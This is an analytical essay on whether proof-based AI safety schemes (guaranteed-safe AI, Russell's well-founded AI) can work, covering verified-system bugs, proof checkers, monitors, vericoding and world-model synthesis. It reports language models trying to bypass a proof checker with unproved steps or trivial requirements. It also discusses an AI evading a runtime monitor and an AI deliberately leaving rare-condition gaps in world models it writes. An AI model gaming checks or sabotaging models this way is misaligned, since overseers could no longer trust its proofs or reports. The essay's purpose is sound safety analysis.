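The best evidence about where verified systems fail comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Such software is hard to write because messages can get lost and machines can crash at any moment. They found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading code and running tests.

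| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | None |
| Code connecting it to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | The specification let the system carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that every program had passed |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the unverified parts of the system. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old message arrived a second time, a server could replace newer data with the old data, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself.

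The faulty tool belonged to IronFleet. One program tried to prove the code correct, and another read its report. When the prover crashed, its report still began with a message that listed no errors, and the second program stopped reading there. It then reported that the code was correct, even if the code contained an obvious contradiction. In this case *e* was meaningless, because no proof existed.

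IronFleet's developers said they had known that the specification allowed a request to take effect more than once, and they did not regard this as an error. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a specification bug because most programmers using the system would expect a request to take effect at most once. They proved from the specification that a counter could reach any value after a single request to increment it.

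These results also support verification. Users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in four comparable unverified systems within a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, but the lack of any protocol bugs in the verified ones is still impressive. They attribute it to a form of redundancy, since a verified component can violate its proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it.

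The faults were also concentrated in a small amount of code, typically a few hundred lines, where the verified parts met the rest of the system. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One technique was to break the program deliberately and check whether it still passed verification. If it did, the specification was probably missing a requirement.

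*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a more recent case with a similar result, an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used data compression program. According to figures quoted on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the program itself. The author found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

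### Trusting the checker

The verified zlib was written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. A GS AI gatekeeper would have to check proofs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

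Independent checkers offer some protection. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several, written by different people in different programming languages. If a gatekeeper required every checker to accept a proof, a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each.

The developers of seL4 consider errors in their main proof checker very unlikely and advise people to worry about the other assumptions instead. This is sensible when the people writing the proofs are honest, because an invalid proof would pass only if their mistake happened to match a bug in the checker. An AI that searches for anything the checker will accept may find the bug first, for the same reason that it finds batteries whose heat the model leaves out.

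### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson's fifth challenge is that a proof about a design does not show that a particular machine matches it. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make certain sequences. The laboratory can check the proof, but it also needs to know that the wires and transistors in its own synthesiser match the ones in the proof, and that nobody has added a backdoor. An inspector would need the full design and would have to take the machine apart to find out, and giving inspectors that much access would create new security risks. The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because the user cannot examine the computer running it.

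Dalrymple and colleagues claim that proof certificates would let parties who hardly trust each other agree that a system is safe. Dickson concludes that these parties would instead need intensive and continuous physical inspections, which leading AI companies are unlikely to accept.

Even without deception, a proof may not apply to the version someone uses. According to the seL4 project, some of the proofs about its operating-system kernel cover only certain processors and configurations. A company that runs the kernel on a different processor may lack some of the verified version's guarantees even if the source code is the same.

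Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is secure hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Such a chip could use its key to sign a statement of which program it is running, and a remote user could check the signature. A chip that someone had opened could no longer produce one. This would solve much of the chatbot problem, at least for the software. The user would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the claim that nobody can extract the key without erasing it.

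Ammann suggests that companies could also prove some properties in "zero knowledge", meaning they could convince others that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a company might prove that it had not used more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. This addresses companies' fear of exposing secrets. Such a proof does not establish that the data describe everything in the building, so inspectors would still have to look for computers the company had left out.

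Dickson's objection applies to every product that regulators approve from a design, including aircraft, and regulators deal with it by inspecting factories and individual machines. Proofs can therefore still be useful, but the objection undermines the claim that they require little trust. A test runs on the actual machine, so it can reveal a manufacturing defect that a proof assumes is absent, though both may miss a hidden backdoor.

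### Stating the assumptions

Ammann accuses critics of overlooking the guarantees that lie between complete certainty and an estimate, such as a proven limit on the probability of harm. When a commenter made the same point to Dickson, he replied that such guarantees are of little interest when adversaries will exploit any weakness and one failure can be catastrophic. He also suspected that a proof with 50% confidence would require almost as detailed a model as a proof with nearly 100%.

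Graded guarantees show that not all advocates promise certainty. But changing *e* does not affect *d* unless the certificate also includes an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. That estimate needs evidence from outside the proof.

A better reply is that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so people know what to check. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example. It lists the following, among others:

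- about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor are correct;
- about 1,200 lines that start up the kernel work properly;
- the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory.

The developers argue that checking a few specific assumptions is far easier than reading thousands of lines of code. They can also eliminate some assumptions. Their earlier paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, worked correctly. This assumption is no longer necessary on some processors, because the proof now covers the compiler's output.

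They acknowledge that their model does not include every way information can leak, such as one program measuring how long another takes. They also write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

A list of assumptions is less useful against problems nobody has foreseen. Row-hammer and Spectre both violate the assumption that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, but that assumption gave auditors no reason to look for these attacks before researchers discovered them. Other assumptions are hard to find because they are part of the model itself. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof about a type of ARM processor. The proof relies on a model of about 7,000 lines, and only a careful reader would notice that the model treats certain unknown values as fixed, when on a real processor they can change from moment to moment. Murray and van Oorschot think this discrepancy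 is probably harmless, but add that few people outside certification laboratories have an incentive to look for such discrepancies.

### Monitors and short deployments

Some assumptions can be checked while the system is running. Ammann proposes a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to a cautious backup if they differ. Suppose the monitor detects a fraction *m* of failed assumptions in time for the backup to prevent harm. The bound becomes

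P(harm) ≤ *e* + *d*(1 − *m*).

If *m* is 90% and the other numbers stay the same, the bound falls from about 1% to about 0.1%, a reduction that no improvement to the proof could achieve.

The monitor has to detect the failure before the harm occurs. A wind gauge can detect unsafe wind before a drone crashes, but the first sign that a model of a virus was wrong might be an outbreak. Like *d*, *m* depends on who chooses the cases. An AI that knows how the monitor works may find plans that look normal until it is too late to prevent the harm.

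Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes again. If an assumption has a 1% chance of becoming false during a year, the chance for a single day is about 0.003%. With daily renewals, the total over a year is still about 1% unless each renewal rechecks the assumption instead of just repeating the proof. A short period also doesn't help with an assumption that was false from the start, such as that a chip has no backdoor.

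Hatfield-Dodds's remark that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed the guarantee is therefore correct only if *d* is zero. Ammann defends a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor is for cases where those conditions fail.

Hatfield-Dodds has a stronger case against the word "guaranteed". Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, but that is true only if the action is impossible in reality, not just in the model. In the discussion of Ammann's post, one GS AI researcher described the approach as a few layers of protection among many, each with holes, and conceded that "guaranteed safe" is then a misnomer.

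Calling a system "proven" can affect what people do. Suppose an unproven system causes harm 2% of the time, but a monitor prevents nine out of ten of these accidents, so the risk is 0.2%. The company then replaces it with a verified system whose assumptions fail 1% of the time, causing harm each time. The new system is safer on its own, but if managers decide that a proven system needs no monitor, the risk rises fivefold to 1%. Murray and van Oorschot suggest that some buyers, whether or not they believe in the proofs, choose verified products to limit their liability, since nobody loses a job for buying one.

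### Russell's "absolute confidence"

In his interview with Schmidt Sciences, Russell says that if his project succeeds, people will benefit from general-purpose AI "while retaining absolute confidence" that it will keep acting in their best interests. He is describing a goal, not an existing system. None of the critics has directed their objection at well-founded AI, but it would apply even to this goal, because absolute confidence would require both *e* and *d* to be zero, and *d* includes the chance that the agent's model of the world, or of what people want, is wrong.

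Well-founded AI could make some parts of *d* very small. Russell's definition includes verified software and hardware that runs only certified programs, and these address many of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found. With enough work, people might become almost certain that an agent reasons correctly from its model. But confidence that it acts in their best interests also depends on the model's accuracy, which verifying the software does not improve.

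Learning adds a difficulty of its own, because the agent that is running may no longer be the one in the proof. In Russell's login program, with the figures assumed earlier, one recommendation raises a 0.1% probability of shared ownership to about 9%, so it can never lead to a suspension. Now suppose that the program learns its numbers from data, and concludes that strangers recommend each other after only 0.05% of their transactions instead of 1%. The same recommendation now gives

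P(same owner | recommendation) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.0005 × 0.999) ≈ 0.66,

and the website suspends both accounts. The old theorem was valid, but it was about a program with different numbers. A theorem that the website never suspends accounts below 50% would survive the change. Engineers therefore need to know which of their theorems depend on numbers that the agent can revise, and to prove those again after each revision or limit how far the numbers can move.

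### Whether reported uncertainty helps

A well-founded agent can tell people how sure it is, which a safety certificate alone does not do. No study cited here tests whether this helps people judge how much to trust such agents, and there are reasons to expect that it could improve or worsen that judgment.

An agent that reports a 9% probability of fraud gives people a reason to investigate further. People can also check its reports against outcomes. If about one in ten of the accounts it rates at 10% turn out to be fraudulent, they have some reason to believe its other ratings of the same kind.

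But the agent calculates its uncertainty from its own model, so the number reflects *e* and usually leaves out *d*. When the careful fraudster's accounts do not recommend each other, the agent reports a 0.001% probability that they share an owner. A number this precise may be more persuasive than "safe", especially to someone who has heard that the system accounts for its own uncertainty. Designers could have the agent reserve some probability for the possibility that its whole model is wrong, but they would have to choose the amount themselves, and the agent would have no model for calculating what would happen in that case.

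Reported uncertainty is most likely to prevent false confidence where events are common enough for people to check the reports. A website can find out within weeks whether its agent's 10% ratings are accurate, if it investigates a random sample of accounts and not only the ones the agent flags. If a laboratory's agent gives a DNA sequence a one in a million chance of causing an epidemic, the laboratory will never see enough epidemics to check that estimate.

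## Whether AI can write the missing models and proofs

Many of the objections so far are partly about labour. With enough experts and time, people could write better world models, clearer specifications and longer proofs. Advocates of provable safety expect AI to supply that labour. Dickson's fourth challenge is that AI will help with the proofs but will not help much with the models until it is too late.

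### The dispute about timing

Dickson argues that the hardest work is building the model and the specification, which must happen before the proof. Writing in 2024, he saw no sign that AI would soon produce workable rules for physics and biology, or collect the data needed to model the human body. He did not expect artificial general intelligence to change this quickly, because the term usually means an AI that matches human experts, and human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. He thought major help, if it came at all, would come from a superintelligence, and by then people would already have had to deal with AI-assisted pathogens and disinformation.

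Dickson doubts that even several orders of magnitude more expert labour would be enough. That is hard to believe for work that consists only of thinking, since a million copies of an expert-level AI, each working nonstop for a year, would put in nearly 9 billion hours. He is more convincing about measurement, because adding more AIs would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

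Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he thought would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Ammann expects AI to help with the models too. She envisions an assistant, like the tools that already help programmers, that would suggest parts of a model, propose changes, and look for cases where the model implies something its author did not intend. AI could also search the scientific literature for hypotheses that a model should include.

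Ammann also responds to the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which scale up learning and search tend to beat methods built on hand-coded knowledge. People often use it to argue against explicit models, but in her view, an AI that learns to write formal models and searches for proofs is itself using scalable learning and search.

Progress on one part of this work is little evidence of progress on the others. A computer can check a proof quickly unless it is extremely long, but only people can judge whether a specification expresses what they want, and checking whether a model fits the world requires observation.

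### Proofs

In early 2025 Ammann pointed to miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems stated in formal language. The share that AI systems could prove had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By August 2025 a system called Seed-Prover had reached 99.6% (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, *A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025), so miniF2F is now too easy to measure further progress. With a companion system for geometry, Seed-Prover also solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

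Proofs about software matter more for AI safety. Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark, tested vericoding, their term for having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and ran nine general-purpose language models on them without special training. Each model usually had five attempts per task. After a failed attempt, it received the error messages and could change the program as well as the proof.

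| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, which has a largely automatic prover | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for programs written in Rust | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean, where the author usually guides the proof | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The models could usually write a program easily but had difficulty proving it correct. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worst in Lean because they had mostly learned to use it for mathematics, not software. The researchers also tested an easier task, completing the proof for an existing Dafny program. The success rate on this task was 68% for one model in June 2024 and 89% for the best single model in 2025. Counting every task that at least one of seven models solved raises the 2025 figure to 96%, which overstates the improvement. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current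 ones would probably do better.

The proof tools checked the results, so nobody had to trust the language models. The models sometimes tried to bypass the checker. They could insert a command that makes Lean accept a step without proof, or replace a requirement with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues wrote a script to catch such tricks and did not let the models change the specification. They also read a sample of the successful answers and found no cheating that the script had missed.

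Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer answers failed more often, so the results do not show that an AI could verify an operating system. But a failed attempt only wastes time, because a gatekeeper rejects anything without a proof.

The optimists have been largely right about proving, and Dickson never disputed that AI would help there. GS AI gains the most from this progress, because it needs a proof or some other certificate for each controller or action it approves. A well-founded agent needs proofs mainly for its inference software and for the verified programs and hardware it runs on. Once engineers have those proofs, each new decision requires inference, which theorem provers do little to speed up.

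### Specifications

One of the benchmark's tasks is to add two binary numbers, written as lists of zeros and ones with the least significant digit first. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value, but it does not limit the list's length. A program that added a million useless zeros to the end of every correct answer would therefore satisfy the specification and pass the proof checker.

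Bursuc and colleagues found real cases of this kind. They had used language models to translate many of the specifications from one language to another and to compare each translation with the original. When people inspected a random sample of the tasks that the AI had solved, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but did not establish what the original author had wanted. People, not AI, had written some of the weak specifications.

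When a specification allowed a trivial program, the models wrote one, even if the specification's author had meant something else. In a separate test, Bursuc and colleagues added a plain-English description of the task, which did not significantly improve the results. A high success rate in vericoding is therefore not evidence that the specifications are right.

Ammann's assistant might catch many such errors. For the addition task, it could show the author an answer followed by a long row of zeros and ask whether that is acceptable. The author would notice the missing limit at once, without reading the formula. This works well when the author can recognise a bad outcome, but less well for approving a DNA sequence, where an expert may not know whether the outcome is bad.

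### World models for video games

Ammann cites WorldCoder as evidence that AI can already write formal models. WorldCoder uses a language model to write a single Python program that describes how an environment behaves, and revises the program when its predictions fail. According to *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), this approach struggles with environments more complex than simple grid worlds because it has to find one large program that explains everything.

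Their own system, PoE-World, asks a language model for hundreds of small programs, each of which describes one regularity. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, one program might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. PoE-World treats each program *i* as a probability distribution *P*<sub>*i*</sub> over what happens next, and combines them by the rule

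P(*o*) ∝ ∏ *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*)<sup>*w*(*i*)</sup>,

where *o* is a possible next observation and *w*(*i*) is the weight of program *i*. The system chooses the weights that best fit the recorded play and discards programs with very low weights.

Suppose a player presses "left" while standing against a wall. One program gives an 80% chance that the player moves left and a 10% chance each of standing still or moving right. A second program, which describes walls, gives an 80% chance of standing still and a 10% chance of moving in each direction. The programs are combined by raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results. If the first program has weight 1 and the second has weight 2, this gives 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for moving left, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for standing still and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for moving right. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities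 of about 11%, 88% and 1%. A program about skulls would not change this result, because a program whose condition is not met gives every outcome the same probability.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the system less than a minute of recorded play for each game, and the player did poorly in those recordings. They measured how accurately the model predicted the next observation and how well an agent scored when it used the model to plan its moves.

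| Method | Average result in *Pong* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Lost by 21 points | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | Lost by 17 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | Lost by 12 | 100 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | Won by 17 | 0 |

PoE-World was the only method to score any points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard game. It did equally well when the researchers rearranged the game's objects into a new level. Its models can exceed 4,000 lines of code. This is a real advance on models of grid worlds, though the agent still lost badly at *Pong*.

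The system works from a list of objects rather than the picture on the screen, and another program has to produce that list from each frame. That program was so unreliable that the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games and their variants. So even here, people had to supply the link between the model and what it describes.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that their models tend to "over-approximate" the possible futures, for instance by predicting a general downward movement instead of the exact physics of a landing. Over-approximation seems to be what GS AI needs, but nobody has proved that the models include everything that can happen in the games. The system also learns strict constraints that rule out some futures. Because it learns them from limited play, a constraint could exclude an event that happens on another level.

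An Atari game is also unusually easy to model, because an AI can replay it with almost no effort whenever a prediction fails. To improve a model of an epidemic in the same way, the AI would have to observe more epidemics.

### Probabilistic programs for new situations

Work that comes closer to well-founded AI uses a language model to write probabilistic programs. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose that when people face a new situation, they build a small mental model of it from whatever knowledge seems relevant, then reason within that model.

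Their system imitates this for short stories about sports tournaments. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, first translates the story and the questions into formal expressions. It then describes in English what else might matter, such as how an athlete's strength affects her speed, and lists which quantities depend on which others. Finally, it writes a probabilistic program, and a general inference algorithm calculates the answers.

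The benefit is clearest when a story contains something unexpected. Suppose an athlete is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong athletes lose 20% of their matches and weak ones 60%. After one loss, the probability that she is strong falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. If a commentator then says she had an injured wrist, a model that doesn't include injuries cannot use this information. If the language model writes a program in which injured athletes lose 60% of the time when strong and 75% when weak, the probability becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 44%. These numbers are invented, but in one of the experiments people who knew nothing about the system did supply such details, including injuries and performance-enhancing drugs.

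Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with those of 78 people in the first experiment, 80 in the second, and 20 in the one with unexpected details. They measured how closely both the average and the spread of the answers matched. The system matched people about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half, and better than the same language model did when answering the questions directly.

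This is evidence that the programs resemble human reasoning, but it cannot be evidence that they are true, because the athletes do not exist. If most people overestimate the effect of an injury, a system that makes the same mistake will score better. The system also accepted the first program that ran and produced answers, without checking whether the program was sensible.

Wong and colleagues do not discuss well-founded AI, but their method is relevant to one of its main weaknesses. The login program failed to detect the careful fraudster because its programmer had not thought of him. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of fraud might well suggest such a fraudster and add the missing lines to the program. A well-founded agent can use a program that is only probably right, so it stands to gain more than GS AI does from such programs.

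However, an agent that worked like this would no longer fit Russell's description very well. People could read each program, but an opaque network would have decided which possibilities the program included. A network that writes the world model sets the rules that the agent reasons with, whereas AlphaGo's networks could not change the rules of Go. If the network writes a new model for each situation, nobody can inspect the models before the agent acts on them.

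Engineers could instead have the network write models in advance and let the agent use only those that people have approved. This would restore most of the transparency, but the agent would again be unprepared for anything the approved models left out. This conflict is smaller for GS AI if it uses one world model for a particular application, such as an electricity grid, because people could examine that model for months before relying on it.

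### Extracting code from a trained network

Tegmark proposes extracting explicit programs from neural networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes training a network to do a task, having an "AI neuroscientist" work out what algorithm it learned, rewriting that algorithm as ordinary code, and proving the code correct. The code would then replace the network.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a small version of this process with Tegmark in *Opening the AI black box*. They trained recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. For each task, they used an automatic search to find the smallest network that made no errors in testing. Their method then simplified the network's weights, grouped its memory states into a limited number of types, and searched for the shortest formulas describing how one state led to the next.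 It wrote the result as a Python program.

One network learned to add binary numbers. Its memory states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. One bit was the digit to write down and the other was the digit to carry, as in the method children learn at school. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program extracted from the network starts on the right with 1 + 1, writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column it adds 1 + 0 and the carried 1, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. It then writes the last carried 1, which gives 100, or 4.

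Michaud and colleagues proved with Dafny that the algorithm adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers far longer than those in the tests. They wrote the proof by hand, but the vericoding results suggest an AI could now write one like it.

The method succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 on which GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, wrote correct programs for 30. But the tasks were tiny, such as adding the last two numbers in a list. The method could extract a program for adding in base 2 but not in base 3, even though the base-3 network made no errors in its tests. The method had particular trouble with networks that stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states.

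Exact code can also be hard to understand. Without the simplification step, the program for adding the last five numbers began by setting its variables to values such as 198, −11 and 483. Its output was right, but a reader would struggle to see why.

More recent work handles larger networks by giving up exactness. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier word as it processes the next. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of each head's behaviour and asked it to write a Python program to reproduce that behaviour. It produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

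Hayes and colleagues measured the match between a program and a head by adding up the smaller of the two weights for each pair of words and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two words and the program puts 0.9 and 0.1, the match is (0.7 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 67%. The best program for each head had an average match of 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B, the largest of the four models. When they replaced the best-matched quarter of the heads with programs, the models got worse at predicting text, by as little as 16% on the usual measure.

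This result is weaker than it sounds, because many of the replaced heads did very little. They mostly attended to the first word, regardless of the text. On question-answering tests, deleting up to about half of GPT-2's heads worked almost as well as replacing them with programs. The programs also determine only where a head attends, and the neural network still computes everything else.

Nobody can prove much about a language model in which a quarter of the heads are readable programs. If Tegmark's process turned the whole network into a readable program, errors in the extraction would make the program perform worse than the network, but they would not make a proof false, because the proof would be about the program that actually runs.

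Even if researchers could extract everything a network has learned as code, they would still have to decide what to prove about it. Everyone agrees on what it means to add two numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian to compare with the code from a pedestrian-recognition network, even if the extracted code is exact. Tegmark predicts in his talk that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, so that researchers could separate them from a much smaller set of algorithms and prove theorems about the algorithms. Such proofs would not show that the facts were true.

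Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would gain the most from successful extraction, since it calls for software that is generally not neural. GS AI does not need extraction because it lets the network stay opaque. Well-founded AI would gain if people could also work out what the extracted variables meant, as they did with the carried digit.

### Trusting a model that an AI wrote

A checker will catch a faulty proof from an untrusted AI, but it cannot catch a faulty world model. If the model leaves out a source of heat, as in the battery example, proofs based on it can still be valid. An AI that both writes the world model and proposes the designs could leave a gap on purpose and exploit it later.

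For this reason Ammann does not want to automate modelling completely. She would train narrow AI systems to assist human experts, and she wants people to be able to audit every finished model. People could audit a page of rules about an electricity grid, but PoE-World's models of simple video games already run to thousands of lines, and a model of anything Dickson worries about would be far longer.

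Testing the model against data will catch most honest mistakes, but it is poor at catching deliberate ones. Suppose an AI writes a model that is accurate except under a condition that occurs once in 100,000 observations. In a test with 10,000 independent observations, there is a 90% chance that the condition never occurs. This sort of sabotage would be easy to hide in a model built like PoE-World's, because each of its programs has no influence on the predictions until that program's condition is met.

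Designers could ask several AIs to write models independently and accept only what is safe in all of them. Suppose three AIs model the wind near a wall and put its maximum speed at 3, 9 and 12 metres per second. A verifier that allows for all three has to show that the drone is safe in winds of up to 12. The guarantee holds if at least one of the models is sound, so another AI could not undermine it by setting its maximum too low. An AI could still keep the drone on the ground by setting an absurdly high maximum, but people would notice that.

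With this arrangement, the guarantee holds as long as any one of the three models is sound. As with backup sensors, it fails if all three share an error, which could happen if they learned from weather records that stop before the worst storms or if the AIs are copies of the same system.

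## Which agenda critics and proponents think can be built

Help from AI would make both agendas easier to build, though not necessarily by the same amount. None of the critics and proponents discussed so far has compared the two agendas' chances of being built. The critics judge GS AI and similar proposals, while Russell judges his own approach. Dalrymple and colleagues count Russell's 2022 essay as an example of GS AI, which may be why they do not treat his work as a rival. Any ranking of the two therefore has to be inferred from what people have said about each separately and from what each side has built.

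### Competing with machine learning

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is arguing against people who propose such software instead of generally capable AI, and he considers that substitute "uncompetitive". He would happily use explicit software where it does better, but he expects that it won't do better at every task, and someone will have to deal with the risks of using machine learning for the rest.

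This argument is a stronger objection to well-founded AI than to GS AI, though Hatfield-Dodds does not apply it to either by name. GS AI keeps the learned system behind a checker and loses only what the checker blocks, while well-founded AI has to perform well by itself because it replaces the learned system.

Suppose an unchecked neural network could cut the cost of running an electricity grid by 10%. In a GS AI system, a gatekeeper approves 70% of the network's proposals, and the operator keeps the old schedule the rest of the time. This saves about 7%, provided that the blocked proposals were no better than the others. A well-founded planner, limited to what its own model can express, saves 5%. It would save more than the GS AI system only if the gatekeeper blocked more than half of the network's proposals. If a company then trains a network that could save 14%, the GS AI system saves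 9.8% with the same gatekeeper, while the well-founded planner still saves 5% until engineers improve it.

These numbers are invented, and a better network might propose stranger schedules that the gatekeeper blocks more often. But GS AI can benefit from progress in machine learning without a redesign. A well-founded agent can benefit only in the parts its designers have left to neural networks, and each such part makes the agent harder to understand.

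Language models, which any alternative has to compete with, have also improved a great deal. In his 2023 testimony, Russell wrote that they could not add long numbers correctly or deliberate for an extended period before answering. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Russell may still be right that larger models alone will not produce general intelligence. But a company that chose well-founded AI over language models today would give up far more than it would have in 2023.

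Russell answers that performance should not be the only test. In his 2024 talk, he imagined an aviation industry that had bred larger and larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the birds were big enough to carry passengers, the regulator refused to certify them because they kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders then lobbied Congress to abolish the rules. Russell compares AI companies to these breeders. They say they cannot make high-confidence statements about safety, but he thinks this is only because they chose a technology that doesn't allow it. Whether well-founded AI can compete therefore depends partly on politics. If the law required high-confidence statements about safety, opaque systems could not be sold for dangerous uses, and a less capable well-founded system might have the market to itself.

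### Tools and agents

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI systems built only as tools will not remain tools, because the only difference between a tool and an agent is "a trivial for-loop". Suppose a company releases a system that only answers questions. A customer can make it control a drone by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the best next command, sends that command to the drone and reports the result back to the system.

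Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning. In his view, an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved, without goals of its own or the freedom to act on them. He agreed that a tool is easy to turn into an agent and said his proposals are meant to address this danger. The gatekeeper sits between the AI and the equipment, so the drone in the example would reject any command without a valid proof, including commands from the customer's loop if it left the proofs out.

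This is a good reply for drones that have a gatekeeper, but it does nothing about drones without one. The work therefore shifts from securing the AI to securing all the equipment somebody might connect to it. Omohundro acknowledged a related difficulty. Governments could regulate powerful AI more easily if it needed enormous data centres, but he took results from early 2025 to suggest that even models small enough for a phone might cause harm. His claim about solving any problem is also too strong, because many problems people care about have no formal statement.

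A well-founded agent is already an agent, so nobody can undermine its safety case by turning it into one. The argument applies more directly to Russell's formal oracles, which he thinks would be "reasonably easy to prove safe" because they can only draw valid conclusions. But suppose a thief gives an oracle an accurate description of a bank's computers and asks which commands would transfer the money to him. The correct answer follows validly from the description, and a loop can run the commands. A proof that the oracle reasons validly doesn't restrict what people can ask it, so oracles would also need controls on their use.

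### Where GS AI might work

Of the proponents, Ammann has been the most specific about where GS AI would work. She means it for AI powerful enough to help criminals or terrorists do large-scale harm, but not powerful enough to discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone. She considers GS AI suitable for managing research and development and for critical software, as well as for the electricity grids and supply chains mentioned earlier. She excludes problems that depend on individual people, unless their actions average out.

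Human behaviour can be easy to bound in aggregate. If each of a million households on a grid independently has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, the number doing so will almost certainly lie between 9,500 and 10,500, even though nobody can predict what a particular household will do. At half-time in a football final, households' decisions are not independent, and a model that assumed they were would badly underestimate demand.

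Each application would be narrow, but Ammann argues that the process for producing them could be general, so that many systems would together cover much of the economy. Every new system still needs its own world model and specification, and the total cost depends on how much of that work AI can do reliably.

Hatfield-Dodds disagrees even about some of the narrow cases. He attended the workshop where the GS AI paper was drafted and declined co-authorship. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects, he argued that none of the approaches guarantees safety, because safety depends on the people and organisations around a machine. As an exercise, he asked what world model and specification for a biology laboratory would stop dangerous outcomes without stopping the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. This puts him in direct disagreement with Ammann, who includes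 research processes among her suitable domains. Her list is more convincing for a factory's supply chain, where managers know in advance what should happen, than for a laboratory, which exists to discover things nobody knows. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Another participant in that discussion had worked on provable security in cryptography, where researchers took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler than a safe society. He asked how proofs that voting systems work correctly could replace a pause in AI development if they offered no protection against AI-designed bioweapons. Omohundro answered that these modest goals were only a first stage. He said he would welcome a pause but did not expect one to last.

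### What Russell thinks is missing

Russell does not claim that well-founded AI is nearly ready. He told the Senate that general-purpose AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs:

- a design that necessarily gives the system a consistent internal world model;
- a way to accumulate knowledge, so that each discovery builds on earlier ones;
- a way to plan and manage activity over long periods.

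He wrote that researchers had core ideas in each area, mostly from outside deep learning, but that the ideas did not yet form an integrated whole and that "key pieces are missing". He considered it very difficult to predict when anyone would find them. His approach therefore lacks more than proofs, because engineers would not know how to assemble a general-purpose agent from understood parts even if nobody demanded safety. GS AI's central component has no such gap, because other companies are already building it.

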